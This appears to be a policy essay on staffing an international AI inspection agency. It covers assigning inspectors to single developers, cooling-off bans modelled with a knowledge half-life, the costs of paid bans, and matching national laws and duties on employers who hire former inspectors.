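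Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for nations to accept that humans must always keep control of AI, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) reports that Britain plans to use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to promote a proposed international agreement, the Manchester Compact, which would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks. Governments could agree to independent checks but have very different ideas of what an inspector would see, from a single answer given by a supervised computer to everything visible during a year of working inside the company.

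### One developer for each inspector

An agency can also limit the damage by dividing developers among its inspectors. An inspector who has examined all five leading developers and then joins one of them brings knowledge of four rivals, while an inspector who has examined only one brings knowledge of one rival at most. She brings none if she joins the company she inspected.

Resident inspectors would suit an agency that divides its staff by company. Scher cites the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Inspectors who stay with one developer also get to know it, as METR's reviewers did with Anthropic.

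Inspectors assigned to a single developer could not compare its safety tests with those of other developers, so they might not realise that the tests were unusually weak. The agency would also have to divide its scarce specialists. Ten experts on biological weapons, split evenly among five developers, would leave two at each, and if one fell ill, nobody there could check the other's judgement.

The agency could let a small group compare results from all five companies after removing their names, much as the OPCW removes the names of chemical plants from some of its files. With only five, though, an expert would often guess which was which. The agency would be safer assuming that this group knew everything and putting the strictest job restrictions on its members, while placing looser ones on most inspectors.

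Dividing the work does not protect the agency's own plans. An inspector who knows only B's file can still join B and tell it what the agency intends to test next, as Brian Sweet did at KPMG. The agency should therefore change its questions when an inspector leaves, or at least the ones she knew.

### Illustration 1: how quickly knowledge loses value

A cooling-off period works by letting knowledge go out of date. If the value of an inspector's knowledge halves over a fixed time, called its half-life, the share of that value left when the cooling-off period ends is 0.5 raised to the power of the period's length divided by the half-life. The table assumes half-lives of six months and five years.

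| Length of ban | Value left with a six-month half-life | Value left with a five-year half-life |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 25% | 87% |
| Two years | About 6% | 76% |

The ban would have to last a little over two years in the first case to bring the value down to 5%. In the second case it would have to last almost 22 years, which is longer than any agency could impose.

Real secrets lose value less smoothly than this. A launch date, for example, loses all its value at once. But the shorter half-life is roughly plausible for training methods. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. If a training secret lost value at the same rate, its value would halve in about seven and a half months, and 33% would remain after a one-year ban.

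Some discoveries stay valuable for longer than this average suggests. According to the same research, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. A former inspector who knew of a discovery that large would still have valuable information to disclose after a year. Knowledge of how a developer guards its weights might also stay useful for years if the developer does not rebuild its defences.

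Efforts to slow AI would make cooling-off periods less effective. If companies improved their models more slowly, as Amodei wants, rivals would take longer to rediscover one another's methods. Under a treaty that banned the research altogether, lawful rediscovery would nearly stop, and a secret method from the last year before the ban could stay useful to a covert project for a decade. The project might not need much equipment to test the method. Scher cites a study that found researchers had developed around half of the innovations in two well-known models using less computing power than eight leading AI chips provide. An inspectorate for a halted industry would therefore have to depend mostly on lasting secrecy duties and on keeping inspectors from learning the methods.

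### Illustration 2: what a paid ban costs

Suppose 40 of an agency's 200 technical staff leave each year, and the agency pays each of them £145,000 during a one-year ban. That salary is the reported pay cap for most staff at Britain's institute. The payments would cost £5.8 million a year, which would add a fifth to the agency's £29 million payroll if all 200 staff earned the same salary. A two-year ban would cost £11.6 million a year once the agency was paying two years' leavers at the same time.

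An agency as small as the American testing centre, with its $10 million budget, could not afford the one-year version, but developers easily could. If five of them split the bill equally, each would pay £1.16 million a year, a small price if it prevented even one leak like that of the $47.5 million recipe in the opening example. A compulsory levy on developers would make those who benefit pay, without letting any of them choose whom to support.

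Recruitment is the harder problem. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to building the most advanced models. An agency of 200 would have to hire from the same small pool. A recruit who could earn £1 million at a developer would still lose £855,000 if she spent a year on her old agency salary after leaving. Paying 40 leavers £1 million each would cost £40 million a year, more than the agency's whole payroll.

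The agency could reduce this burden by ending an inspector's access to developers' material as soon as she gives notice. If she gave six months' notice, she could spend that time training new staff or writing tests for publication. With a six-month half-life, her knowledge would lose half its value by her last day. Another six months of paid leave would reduce it to 25% of its original value, the same as a full year's ban, and would cost £2.9 million a year instead of £5.8 million. Ending access early would also give her less chance to copy files, although someone planning to do that could copy them before giving notice.

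The payments could also go only to those who know the most. If the agency had a group of ten people who compared developers, and two left each year, a one-year ban for them would cost £290,000. Everyone else could take a new job immediately but would have to stay off projects that overlapped with a rival's work they had seen. This seems better value than a ban on all 40 leavers, because the money would go to people who know several companies' secrets, and most recruits would not have to plan for a year-long ban.

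### Matching laws and duties on employers

An agency could stop paying someone who broke the ban, but not much else. Like the OPCW, which can censure former staff, refuse to rehire them or withhold benefits, it would have no prosecutors of its own. Member countries would need to pass laws that covered:

- using confidential information as well as disclosing it, whether the former inspector had a file or only remembered it
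- conduct after leaving the agency, by citizens and residents, wherever it took place
- the agency's inspection plans, whether or not a court would call them property

National laws against leaks would have to match, because former inspectors can choose where to live. If ten countries had advanced developers, a moderate criminal penalty for leaks in all ten would protect developers better than a severe one in only nine, because companies in the tenth could openly recruit former inspectors for what they know.

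American law already has models for the first item on the list, and Scher and colleagues cite two of them to support restrictions on research. Export rules treat sharing controlled technology with a foreign person as an export that needs a licence, even if nothing crosses a border. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government forbid inventors to publish or use their own inventions. A treaty could borrow from both, but prosecutors would still have to prove what a former inspector had said or used.

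Matching laws would not help much if a government wanted the secret for itself. Developers who fear a foreign state more than a competitor should therefore put most of their effort into the supervised check and accept that their own governments will want the same protection when they inspect others.

Companies that hire former inspectors also need duties, backed by penalties as large as those Goldman Sachs paid after its leak. An AI developer could be required to tell the agency when it hired a former inspector, keep her off the projects named in her conditions, and record how the teams around her reached their decisions.

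An agency like the one in the draft treaty could threaten developers with something stronger than a fine, because no developer could start a larger training run without its inspectors' approval. The agency could make that approval depend on obeying the hiring rules. But under the draft, the American and Chinese inspectors could each withhold approval, and either group might use a doubtful accusation about a new employee to delay the other country's companies. An independent panel would have to decide whether a developer had broken the hiring rules before anyone could stop its training run for that reason.
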